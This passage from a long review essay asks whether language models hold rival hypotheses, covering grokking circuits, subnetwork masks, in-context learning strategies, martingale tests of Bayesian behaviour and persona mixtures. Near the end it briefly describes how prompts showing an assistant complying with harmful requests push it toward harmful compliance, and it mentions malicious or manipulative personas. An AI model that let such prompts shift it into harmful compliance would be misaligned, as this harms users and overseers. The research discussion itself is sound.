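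This method does not search step by step, so it is less able to create behaviour. In one test, restoring the missing weights in a single early layer reversed one of the four personality traits, so the effect depended on identifiable parts of the network. But the example text still determined which weights survived. The main experiments had no control with random weights, and they did not test whether the full model's output was an average over these subnetworks.

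In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to a language model's weights thousands of times, kept the versions that did best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers by voting. This often improved performance substantially, and the versions that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others. They concluded that the weight settings near a large model's own include many that specialize in different tasks. This interpretation is disputed because a control changes what the results support.

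Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, repeated the selection and voting without changing the model's weights. Instead, they gave each version a fixed random preference for some words over others. On a mathematics test, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they perturbed the weights and tried the same number of versions. Useful experts may still exist near the trained weights, but the gains from perturbing the weights do not show that they do, because varied outputs, selection and voting are enough to produce such gains.

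Masks can also help predict errors without representing hypotheses. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeatedly switched off random attention heads, which move information between words, in one layer of a language model. When the answer was in a supplied passage, disagreement between the masked versions predicted errors at least as well as semantic entropy in ten of twelve comparisons. When the model had to answer from memory, disagreement did no better than the model's ordinary confidence, and often worse. Kim and colleagues interpret disagreement as a sign that an answer depends on a few fragile paths, not as uncertainty about the model's parameters.

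Another obstacle to extracting subnetworks from one model is their shared training history. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that shared the first part of a run and then continued separately. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed. Subnetworks of a finished model are the extreme case, since they share the entire run.

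## Are memorizing and generalizing circuits rival hypotheses?

A search for masks can create the rules it seems to find, so a stricter test needs a network whose computations researchers already understand. The best understood are small networks that learn arithmetic. Early in training, such a network may answer every training example correctly but fail on new ones. After many more passes through the same examples, it starts to answer the new ones correctly too. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

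During the delay, the network seems to contain two circuits, or parts that carry out identifiable computations. One has memorized the training answers, and the other applies a general rule. If both fit the training data but disagree about new inputs, they might be the rival hypotheses that the consensus rule requires.

### Two computations in one network

The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but it took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to generalize.

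From the finished network's weights and activations, they worked out how it adds. It turns each number into angles on a circle and combines the angles of the two inputs, a and b. Each possible answer c then gets a score that is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

with one term for each of five values of k, called the key frequencies. At the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. If all five terms have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5, while an answer that is off by one scores about −2 because most of its cosines are negative.

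A memorized list of answers has no reason to follow these five frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues expected it to be spread across all of them. This let them split the network's scores in two. Keeping only the key frequencies isolates the general rule, and removing only the key frequencies leaves whatever else the network has learned. Applying both operations throughout training revealed three phases:

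| Phase | Epochs | Training loss without key frequencies | Loss with only key frequencies | Test loss of full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The general rule therefore developed for thousands of epochs before it visibly affected test performance. Test performance improved suddenly during cleanup, when weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, removed the memorized answers. In the finished network, keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

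Each operation gives a predictor with an output for every pair. But these curves do not show that both predictors ever fitted the training data well at the same time. During circuit formation, the memorizing part was already getting worse on the training pairs while the general rule improved.

### Efficiency and ungrokking

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why training drops a circuit that already fits the data. A network's score for an answer is called a logit, and larger gaps between logits mean more confident predictions. Once every training answer is correct, larger logits still reduce the loss, but they require larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller parameters, and training strengthens the more efficient circuit while weakening the other.

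A memorizing circuit has to store each new training example, while a generalizing circuit needs no extra storage because its rule already covers them. Memorizing is therefore more efficient than generalizing for very small datasets and less efficient for large ones, and the two are equally efficient at a critical dataset size in between. Grokking occurs above this size if the network learns the general rule more slowly than it memorizes.

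To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. They trained others on enough correct data that the general rule produced nearly all the output. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger parameters to produce the same logits, while the generalizing networks did not.

The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They took networks that had learned to add every pair and continued training them on a small subset of the same examples. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell sharply to near zero. The subset size at which this happened hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts.

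In ungrokking, the network fails to retain a true hypothesis even though no evidence counts against it, since the general rule still gives the correct answer to every remaining example. An explicit Bayesian learner that had seen all the pairs would not abandon the rule after seeing some of them again. The network loses it because the remaining examples can be memorized with smaller weights than the rule needs.

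Near the critical size, both circuits can persist. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with partial generalization, which the paper calls semi-grokking. One run settled at 83% accuracy on new pairs. Other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

A simplified model in the paper shows how much of a less efficient circuit should remain. It assumes that all the circuits produce the same logits on the training data and that the network adds these logits together, giving each circuit a weight. Let P be the size of the parameters a circuit needs to produce logits of a standard size, and suppose that multiplying its parameters by c multiplies its logits by c to the power κ (kappa). If κ is at least 2, only the most efficient circuit gets any weight. If κ is less than 2, each circuit's weight is proportional to

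P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)).

If one circuit needs parameters twice as large as another's, it gets one eighth of the other's weight when κ = 1.2 and none when κ = 2. Whether two circuits that fit the data equally well can coexist therefore depends on how the network's outputs scale with its parameters.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete, since grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay. The critical size also depends on what a network has already learned. Networks that had already learned the general rule kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while one that started from random parameters needed about 2,000 to reach that level. Varma and colleagues also had no independent description of how the network memorizes, so they defined the memorizing circuit's logits as what remained after subtracting the general rule's logits.

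### Adding logits and averaging probabilities

Even when two circuits coexist, the network's output is not a mixture of their predictions. A mixture averages probabilities, whereas circuits in this account add their logits, and the network converts the total into probabilities. (Some research on in-context learning does model a transformer's output as an average of memorizing and generalizing predictors.)

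With only two possible answers, a and b, the probability of a is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the logit of a minus the logit of b. Suppose one circuit strongly favours a and another strongly favours b:

| Predictor | z | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|
| First circuit alone | +4 | 0.982 |
| Second circuit alone | −3 | 0.047 |
| Network that adds their logits | +1 | 0.731 |
| Mixture with equal weights | not a sum of logits | 0.515 |

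If we applied the consensus rule to the two circuits, the minimum probabilities would be 0.047 for a and 0.018 for b, and the rule would query with the remaining probability, 0.935. The network's own output of 0.731 looks like mild confidence in a.

Adding logits multiplies the circuits' probabilities for each answer and rescales them to sum to one, so one very confident circuit can override the other. If the second circuit's z were −10, the network's probability for a would be only 0.002, although the first circuit still gives it 0.982. An equal mixture would give 0.491, because a hypothesis with weight w always contributes at least w times its own probability. Because of this floor, a mixture's total prediction error grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. A network that adds logits has no such floor, so that guarantee does not apply to its output.

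A circuit's strength also differs from a posterior weight. Halving a hypothesis's posterior weight reduces its influence on the mixture without changing its own predictions, but halving the first circuit's logits changes its prediction from 0.982 to 0.881. A circuit's strength therefore reflects both how much it contributes and how confident its prediction is.

We can still separate the circuits and apply the consensus rule to them directly, but this works only if the circuits are rival explanations of the same data.

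### A rule and its exceptions

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied a task whose inputs are lists of 40 numbers, each either +1 or −1. The answer is the product of three of them, and the network has to learn which three. Before grokking, its predictions depended on a large, dense subnetwork. Afterwards, six or eight of its 1,000 hidden units were enough to reproduce its predictions. The weights of those units grew rapidly around the time of grokking, while those of most other units shrank.

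Merrill and colleagues found that the earlier subnetwork is "not exactly memorizing", so this may not be a simple case of one hypothesis replacing another. In a separate experiment on modular addition, accuracy on new pairs before grokking matched the share of those pairs that appeared in the training set in reverse order. The network had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a before it learned to add. On division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, accuracy on new pairs was near zero at this stage.

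A network trained on partly wrong labels can keep both its memorizing and generalizing circuits. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks on modular addition with 35% of the training answers replaced at random. Without weight decay or similar measures, a network learned the wrong answers and still got nearly all new pairs right. The researchers ranked its units by how closely their weights followed a single frequency, as the general rule requires. Removing units from the bottom of the ranking up reduced accuracy on the wrong labels but left accuracy on new pairs high. Removing them from the top down had the opposite effect.

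The two groups of units are separable, but together they implement one hypothesis about the training data, which is to add the numbers except for certain listed pairs, rather than two competing ones. One group applies the general rule, which does not fit the wrong labels, and the other produces those labels as exceptions. With enough weight decay, the exceptions almost disappeared, and the network gave correct sums even for the pairs with wrong labels.

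Such a division of labour may be common. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that many realistic tasks require both generalization and memorization. A language model, for example, has to apply grammar to new sentences and remember that Paris is the capital of France. Finding a circuit for each would not be evidence of uncertainty about which hypothesis is right.

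Separating the parts also takes knowledge of the task. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks with up to 80% of the labels wrong. Even at 80%, they recovered nearly perfect accuracy on new pairs by keeping only the dominant frequency in each unit's weights. The networks had learned the rule, but the errors they memorized had masked it.

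Liu and Lu then ranked units by the largest effect each could have on the output and kept the strongest, which requires no knowledge of frequencies. This helped much less than the frequency method, because the rule was spread across many units that also took part in memorization. Even the frequency method does not separate the network cleanly, since the outputs of the two parts do not sum to the output of the original network. They suggest that extracting a rule after training may require prior knowledge of its structure.

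### Two rules of grammar

A better example of rival hypotheses comes from grammar. To turn "the dog can chase the cats that can't swim" into a question, we move "can" to the front. This could be explained by a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "does", or by one that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "the dog that can't swim can run", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "can't the dog that swim can run?"

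Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers on questions that fit both rules. They then froze the parameters and searched for subnetworks by switching off some of the 48 attention heads. One search rewarded correct answers on 100 sentences where the two rules give different answers. Another rewarded fitting the training data while getting those sentences wrong.

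At an intermediate stage of training, the full network chose the correct auxiliary for 30% of the sentences on which the rules disagree. The subnetwork found by the first search chose it for all of these sentences, and the one found by the second search chose it for none of them, though it still fit the training distribution perfectly. Both kinds of subnetwork could still be found for most of the 300,000 training steps, even as the full network moved closer to the correct rule.

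Two controls make it less likely that these rules are artifacts of the search. All the searches failed on networks with random parameters. They also failed to find the first-auxiliary rule in networks whose training data included 10,000 examples that contradicted it, even after the researchers tried 128 combinations of search settings. The second control is more informative because those networks had also learned useful features. These results fit the mixture view, in which a rule remains available only while it is consistent with the training data.

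The result also depended on the network's design. In networks with only one attention head per layer, the searches found neither rule on average, although the full networks generalized fairly well.

Ahuja and colleagues also compared explicit grammars on a simpler task, choosing between singular and plural verbs. Transformers tended to generalize according to sentence structure when a structured grammar had a higher posterior probability than one based on word order, and failed to do so in a case where the word-order grammar had the higher posterior. This result links the full network's preference to a posterior, but it does not assign posterior weights to the subnetworks.

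### Subnetworks with a common core

Evidence from pretrained language models is less favourable. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studies BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. Answering yes whenever the sentences share many words is a shortcut that sometimes fails. For example, "the doctor advised the president" does not imply "the president advised the doctor".

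They removed half of the model's components in 12 different ways, each time looking for a subnetwork that matched the full model's predictions. All 12 subnetworks came within about three percentage points of the full model on ordinary examples. But on sentences such as "if the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply that the actor ran, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One subnetwork did much better on these sentences than on examples that swap the subject and object, and another did the reverse.

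This resembles disagreement between hypotheses, but the subnetworks were not independent rivals. They all shared nine attention heads, including the much smaller subnetworks that followed the shortcut almost completely. Random subnetworks of that smaller size would have practically no heads in common. Four of the nine heads mainly linked words that appeared in both sentences, which is useful for the shortcut.

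Removing three of these heads cut the full model's accuracy on swapped sentences from 86.7% to 3.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary examples fell by only 2.9 points. If the heads only supported a rival rule, removing them should instead have made the model rely less on the shortcut. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns simple features and then generalizes by adding heads that build on them. Consistent with this, the smallest subnetwork that could match the full model on difficult sentences grew as the model generalized, whereas grokking in the product task shrank the active subnetwork.

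The subnetworks therefore seem to perform the same computation with different parts missing. We can use their disagreement to find sentences that depend on the removed heads, much as we can use dropout to find fragile predictions. The findings also held for RoBERTa and GPT-2, with some differences in GPT-2, but Bhaskar and colleagues caution that models with 7 billion or more parameters may generalize differently.

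More recent work has not found clearly rival circuits in larger models. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers follow identical reasoning paths whether or not they have grokked. On its account, grokking only integrates memorized facts into existing circuits. The experiments used models with shared parameters, and the paper notes that the results may not extend to standard designs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely tracked a circuit's formation.

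Larger models may be harder to divide. Varma and colleagues explain grokking using two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between, but they note that realistic tasks draw on many circuits that contribute different things, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues also needed extensive manual analysis to understand one small network, and their measurements apply only to the type of task it was trained on.

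### Circuits as inputs to the consensus rule

In modular addition and the grammar task, researchers can run each part as a complete rule and compare their predictions on the same input. That meets the first two requirements, but the comparison is not always useful. A circuit that has only memorized its training pairs gives essentially arbitrary answers to new ones. With 113 possible answers, it would agree with the general rule by chance less than 1% of the time, so a cautious learner would query on almost every new pair. The disagreement would show only that the pair is new, which the learner could also find out by checking a list of the training examples.

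The grammar rules disagree in fewer cases. They give the same answer for many new sentences and differ only where the training data don't determine which rule is correct. Testing one such sentence would be enough to distinguish them.

Neither case provides suitable weights for the hypotheses. A circuit's strength reflects its efficiency, and a search for subnetworks does not measure how plausible each one is. We could give two known rules equal weight, but both might be false. Training also does not reliably retain hypotheses. Weight decay can eliminate a memorizing circuit that fits all the data, and ungrokking can eliminate the true rule. The grammar networks kept both rules that the researchers looked for, but they may not have kept every other rule that fitted the data.

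The searches in the grammar study also started with sentences on which the researchers knew the rules would disagree, along with the correct answers. A learner uses the consensus rule to find such inputs, so it cannot rely on a search that requires them in advance.

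## Can a transformer's predictions be explained as a weighted average of strategies?

The grammar study looked for rival rules inside a network. Researchers can also list the strategies a network might be using and check whether a weighted average of them reproduces its predictions. The most developed attempt concerns in-context learning, in which a model adapts its predictions to the examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. For example, a language model that reads "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:" can continue with "chien" without being told to translate into French.

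Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on problems of this kind and predicted their outputs with a weighted average of two strategies. If the networks really compute this average, they might supply both the hypotheses and the weights that the consensus rule needs.

### Two predictors

Each network was trained by meta-learning on a fixed collection of 4 to 4,096 tasks. In the simplest setting, each task is an urn containing several types of ball in its own proportions. Balls are drawn with replacement, and the network predicts the type of the next one.

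Two strategies work well. A memorizing predictor stores the proportions of every training urn and averages them, weighting each urn by its posterior probability. A generalizing predictor treats all possible proportions as equally plausible, so it adds one to the count of each type of ball and predicts the resulting shares.

Suppose there are only two training urns of red and blue balls, one 90% red and the other 10% red. After six red balls and four blue ones, the first urn is 81 times as likely as the second, so the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.89. The generalizing predictor gives it 7/12, or 0.58. The memorizing predictor's high probability is justified if the balls come from a training urn, but the predictor would do badly on a new urn with equal numbers of each colour.

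Wurgaft and colleagues also studied two other settings:

| Setting | What the network predicts | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The next ball | Averages over the training urns | Uses the counts in the sequence |
| Linear regression | The output of a noisy linear formula, after seeing examples | Averages over the formulas used in training | Fits a new formula to the examples |
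| Classification | The label of an item that appeared earlier in a slightly different form | Recognizes the item from training and ignores the context | Finds similar items in the context and copies their labels |

In all three, networks behaved like the memorizing predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalizing one when trained on many. With a moderate number of tasks, they generalized at first and then shifted towards memorizing as training continued, which made them worse at new tasks. Grokking happens in the opposite order, with memorization first.

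The researchers modelled the network's output as

p(M) × M's prediction + p(G) × G's prediction,

where M is the memorizing predictor, G is the generalizing one, and the weights p(M) and p(G) sum to one. With p(M) = 0.7, the network in the two-urn example would give red a probability of 0.80. They call the account hierarchical because M and G are themselves Bayesian averages over tasks.

### What sets the weights

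The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is. After N training steps, the logarithm of p(M)/p(G) is

γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β),

where L is a predictor's average loss on training sequences and K is its complexity. The first term is the evidence for memorizing. It is usually positive because every training sequence does come from one of the training tasks, which M knows and G does not. The second term is usually a penalty on M, which has to store all those tasks. Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalizes, but the evidence keeps growing and eventually outweighs it.

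A predictor's true complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, cannot be calculated. The researchers estimated it by compressing each predictor's code, together with any stored data it needed, and taking the size of the smallest file. They then fitted three parameters to the networks' outputs. γ scales the evidence, α controls how quickly the returns from further training diminish, and β controls how strongly complexity counts against a predictor.

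The formula fit the networks' predictions very well. Wurgaft and colleagues produced 72 sets of 11 training runs by varying the size of the networks and the tasks. In each set, they fitted the parameters on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks and held back the rest. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the predictions for linear regression. For classification, its agreement with the predictions was 0.92, and for the urns, its rank correlation with them was 0.97. The calculated weights had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with how much nearer a network's predictions were to M than to G.

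The formula also predicts when generalization will fade. The two predictors have equal weight when the evidence equals the penalty, which happens at

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × (L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, for example, the exponent would be 2, so doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the training needed before memorization took over. With enough tasks, M and G make nearly the same predictions on training sequences, so the difference in loss approaches zero and generalization could last indefinitely. In the urn setting, the time to the crossover grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted, although the two longest runs departed from the predicted times.

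The account has gaps. It applies only after early training, once some average of M and G comes close to the network's output, so the fit mainly tests whether the formula gives the right weights. With a constant learning rate, networks often stopped short of full memorization, which the formula does not predict. In three classification conditions, compression gave M and G roughly the same complexity, although the networks clearly tended to memorize when there were few items. The researchers multiplied the code size of G by five in those conditions to restore the fit.

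### Do both strategies exist inside the network?

Wurgaft and colleagues did not look inside their networks, and they say they have no explanation for how a transformer would weight the two strategies. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits in a similar setting in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which move between ten states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. To find which connections mattered, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

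The memorizing and generalizing strategies used different circuits. The best generalizing strategy relied on an induction head, a pair of attention layers. The first layer marks each position with the state that came before it. The second finds which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state. If state 3 has usually led to state 7 in this sequence, the circuit predicts 7 after a 3, whether or not the chain appeared in training.

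The best memorizing strategy used a component that Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the codes over the whole sequence, and uses the average, called a task vector, to retrieve the stored probabilities of a training chain. When the researchers replaced the task vector for a sequence from chain A with one from chain B, the network predicted as if the sequence came from chain B. The task vectors also appeared to encode the posterior weights of the training chains, so this circuit seems to represent a weighted list of hypotheses about which chain generated the sequence.

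These results show that a transformer can implement both strategies, but not that it averages their outputs. Gibson and colleagues write the prediction as a weighted average of two circuits, but they use this average to explain why one circuit comes to dominate. If the average favours the circuit that predicts better at the time, the other gets a weaker training signal and falls further behind. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

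Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them without forming an induction head. Networks trained on more chains formed one, but would eventually switch to memorizing if there were no more than an estimated 7,000 chains. Two experiments supported the idea of a race between memorizing and forming an induction head. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold of 94. Speeding up memorization, by telling the network which chain it was reading, raised the threshold tenfold.

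This is hard to reconcile with weights that depend only on loss and complexity, since slowing one circuit's learning doesn't change either of them. At 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random seed either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives a single weight for each combination of task count and training steps, so near the boundary it would predict a blend of the two strategies. Each network had instead largely settled on one strategy, though the average of many such networks might be a blend.

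The two strategies are not always separable either. In a simplified model, the task recognition head could also generalize to new chains if the task vector was large enough and the training data diverse enough. Such a network could move from memorizing to generalizing while using the same circuit, and its predictions might still fit an average of M and G. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that strategies can both cooperate and compete during training, which also makes them less likely to be independent parts.

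### What a martingale test checks

Researchers can't write down M and G for a large language model, because they don't have a list of the tasks in its training text. But they can test whether its predictions are consistent with any mixture of a certain kind. The test applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a clinical trial with 100 patients. After seeing results for 50, a researcher uses a language model to generate results for the other 50, one at a time. If the model has no information that distinguishes the remaining patients, it should give patient 51 and patient 100 the same chance of recovery. Generating results for the patients in between should not, on average, change its prediction for patient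 100, because those results provide no new evidence.

This requirement is called the martingale property. Take the earlier collection of coins, half of them two-headed and half fair. After one head, the Bayesian average gives another head a probability of 5/6. If the next toss is a head, this rises to 0.9, and if it is a tail, it falls to 0.5. The average of the two possibilities is

5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 5/6,

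so the prediction for the third toss is the same as for the second.

Each coin in a mixture has the same chance of heads on every toss, so the weighted average of the coins does too. If a model gives the next toss a 5/6 chance of heads and, without seeing the result, gives the toss after it a 0.7 chance, no set of coins and weights can reproduce its predictions. The same argument holds for any mixture of hypotheses that treat the observations as independent draws from one source.

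A model that fails the test could still be a mixture of some kind. It might give some weight to the hypothesis that the sequence follows a pattern, or that its writer will soon change the subject, and its predictions could then reasonably drift. Passing also doesn't show that a model contains several hypotheses. A model that gives heads a 50% chance on every toss passes perfectly, but it has only one hypothesis and learns nothing.

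### Tests on language models

Falck and colleagues tested several models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed most of them 50 tosses of a simulated coin and had them generate more. Over the next 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Over 100 tosses, more models left that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a task that described symptoms and diseases in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

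They put less emphasis on the long sequences, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. The failures on shorter sequences are therefore better evidence against a mixture.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that language models broadly update on coin tosses as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the deviations came from poor priors rather than faulty updating, and with enough tosses the evidence outweighed the prior.

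The most direct reply to Falck and colleagues came from Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that language models are not exact mixtures, since changing the order of exchangeable examples changes the predictions, but argue that we should measure how much this worsens the predictions. They use the KL divergence from the correct Bayesian prediction to the model's, which is the average extra surprise per observation. After 256 binary observations, it was 0.020 bits for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 bits for a 14-billion-parameter one. Both figures were calculated with a small uniform component added to the models' predictions.

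With few observations, the models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequencies in the data, which give zero probability to anything not yet seen. Chlon and colleagues traced much of the sensitivity to order to the signals that mark each word's position. Small transformers trained without these signals made the same predictions regardless of input order.

This is a good defence of the models as predictors, but the consensus rule requires more than a low average error. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 2% gives an outcome a probability of 100%, and all the others give it zero. A Bayesian mixture would give the outcome a probability of 2%. A model that gave it only 0.5% would have lost three quarters of that hypothesis's influence, but its average error would rise by about 0.02 bits. An average error this small therefore doesn't show that a model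 has retained its less likely hypotheses. Chlon and colleagues say that their results do not show literal posterior distributions inside transformers.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same question many times in a row, with each answer added to the context before the next. The answer probabilities drifted over about the first five answers, then settled. Drift fell when they first supplied a few answers the model had given independently, and fell further when they fine-tuned the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

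The stable probabilities may have little to do with the question itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that the probabilities settle because the model uses its earlier answers as a summary of its own uncertainty. But a program that started each answer with one vote, added a vote each time it chose that answer, and picked answers in proportion to their votes would pass the test exactly without reading the question. Less drift also did not always come with better-calibrated confidence. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

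*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses a test that does not require exchangeable data. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists exactly when a forecaster's probabilities contradict one another. If a model assigns a 30% probability to two shares both rising, but only 25% to the first one rising, someone can profit by betting against it. No mixture of coherent hypotheses could produce these forecasts, because an average of coherent probabilities is always coherent. On stock market questions, forecasts with more complex logical relationships were less coherent, even from models that did well on simpler ones. A model's answers to separate questions therefore need not come from any single set of hypotheses and weights.

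### From known tasks to open-ended text

In the urn setting, M and G are separate rules that both make predictions on the same sequence. If both were in the top set in the two-urn example, the consensus rule would use the lower of their two probabilities for each color, 0.58 for red and 0.11 for blue, and query with the remaining probability of 0.31. But the network contributes very little to this, because the researchers wrote both predictors from the list of training tasks and the distribution that generated them, and could run the rule on those formulas without training a network.

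For a model trained on open-ended text, researchers would first have to find its strategies and describe each one well enough to run it on any input. Tracing circuits might help, but Gibson and colleagues already knew which four strategies to look for and which chain had produced each sequence. To calculate the weights in the average, researchers would then need each strategy's loss on the training text and a measure of how hard the strategy is for a transformer to implement. Wurgaft and colleagues call their simple measure of complexity a crucial limitation, even for tasks they designed themselves.

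Researchers would also need to show that no strategy was missing from the average. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula on sequences from the training tasks but have not yet extended it to new tasks. A third strategy that affected one sequence in a million would hardly change an R² of 0.97.

Falck and colleagues explain that the martingale property can be used to find hypotheses without listing them in advance. If a model has the property, we can let it generate many long continuations and record where its predictions settle in each. With the two kinds of coin, after one head, about two thirds of the continuations would be all heads, and in the rest the share of heads would settle near one half, which gives the correct hypotheses and weights. But the method needs long continuations, and Falck and colleagues found more drift in those. It also recovers context-level hypotheses, not rival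 rules that the model might have learned in training.

Under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, if two such rival rules have the same training loss, the evidence term is zero and their relative weight stays at its prior value however long training continues. The network would then keep a rival that the data had not ruled out, as an explicit Bayesian learner does. Their experiments could not test this properly, because M and G have nearly equal losses only when they make nearly the same predictions. The closest thing to a test is Gibson and colleagues' threshold of 94 chains, where individual networks tended to end up with one circuit or the other.

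## Is a language model a mixture of personas?

To treat a language model as an average over strategies, researchers need a list of those strategies. One candidate is a list of personas, which are characters with their own traits and aims that the model can simulate. Different people write differently, so a model might predict text partly by inferring what kind of person is writing and simulating that character. If an AI assistant's behaviour comes from a weighted set of personas, such as a helpful one and a malicious one, these might serve as the hypotheses for the consensus rule.

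### Authors, simulators and role play

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels.

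The articles the network generated divided almost evenly among the three types of author. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth position in an article. This is about the best possible score if each position holds one statement and the two sets are equally large, because an author who believes both sets will draw the first five statements from the same set about 6% of the time, and then looks exactly like an author who believes only that set.

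In this example the training data are a mixture, so the best predictor is a posterior average over the types of author. Ordinary text has no such list of types. Andreas also notes that real models infer the author less consistently, since their output sometimes contradicts itself within a single passage.

In 2022, the online writer janus similarly described a language model as a simulator and the characters it produces as simulacra. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed this view into an account of chatbots. On this account, a chatbot plays a role that the conversation so far has only partly specified, and it maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit, without ever committing to one.

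They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. The chatbot is supposed to think of an object, and the user asks yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

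The game shows that the chatbot had not settled on an object, but not that it contained a separate hypothesis for each possible object. A program with the single rule "name a random object that fits the answers so far" would behave the same way. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether networks explicitly represent the characters. They also point out that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in notes the user cannot see.

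### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this view to AI assistants. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then post-train it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to the paper, pretraining produces a distribution over personas, which includes hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each response in post-training then acts as evidence, raising the weight of the personas that would have given it and lowering the weight of the others.

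The result is still a distribution, and the conversation can shift it further. For example, a prompt that shows the Assistant complying with many harmful requests is strong evidence that it complies with any harmful request.

If this is right, personas can be training-level hypotheses. During pretraining, each persona is a hypothesis about who is writing the current document. During post-training, the hypotheses are about one recurring character, and each persona is a rule for how that character responds to anything a user might write. The network would then keep several rival rules throughout post-training and adjust their relative weights instead of settling on one.

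Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of the view, in which fine-tuning only updates the pretrained model's distribution in a roughly Bayesian way. They judge this version somewhat stronger than the evidence supports.

### Evidence from how models generalize

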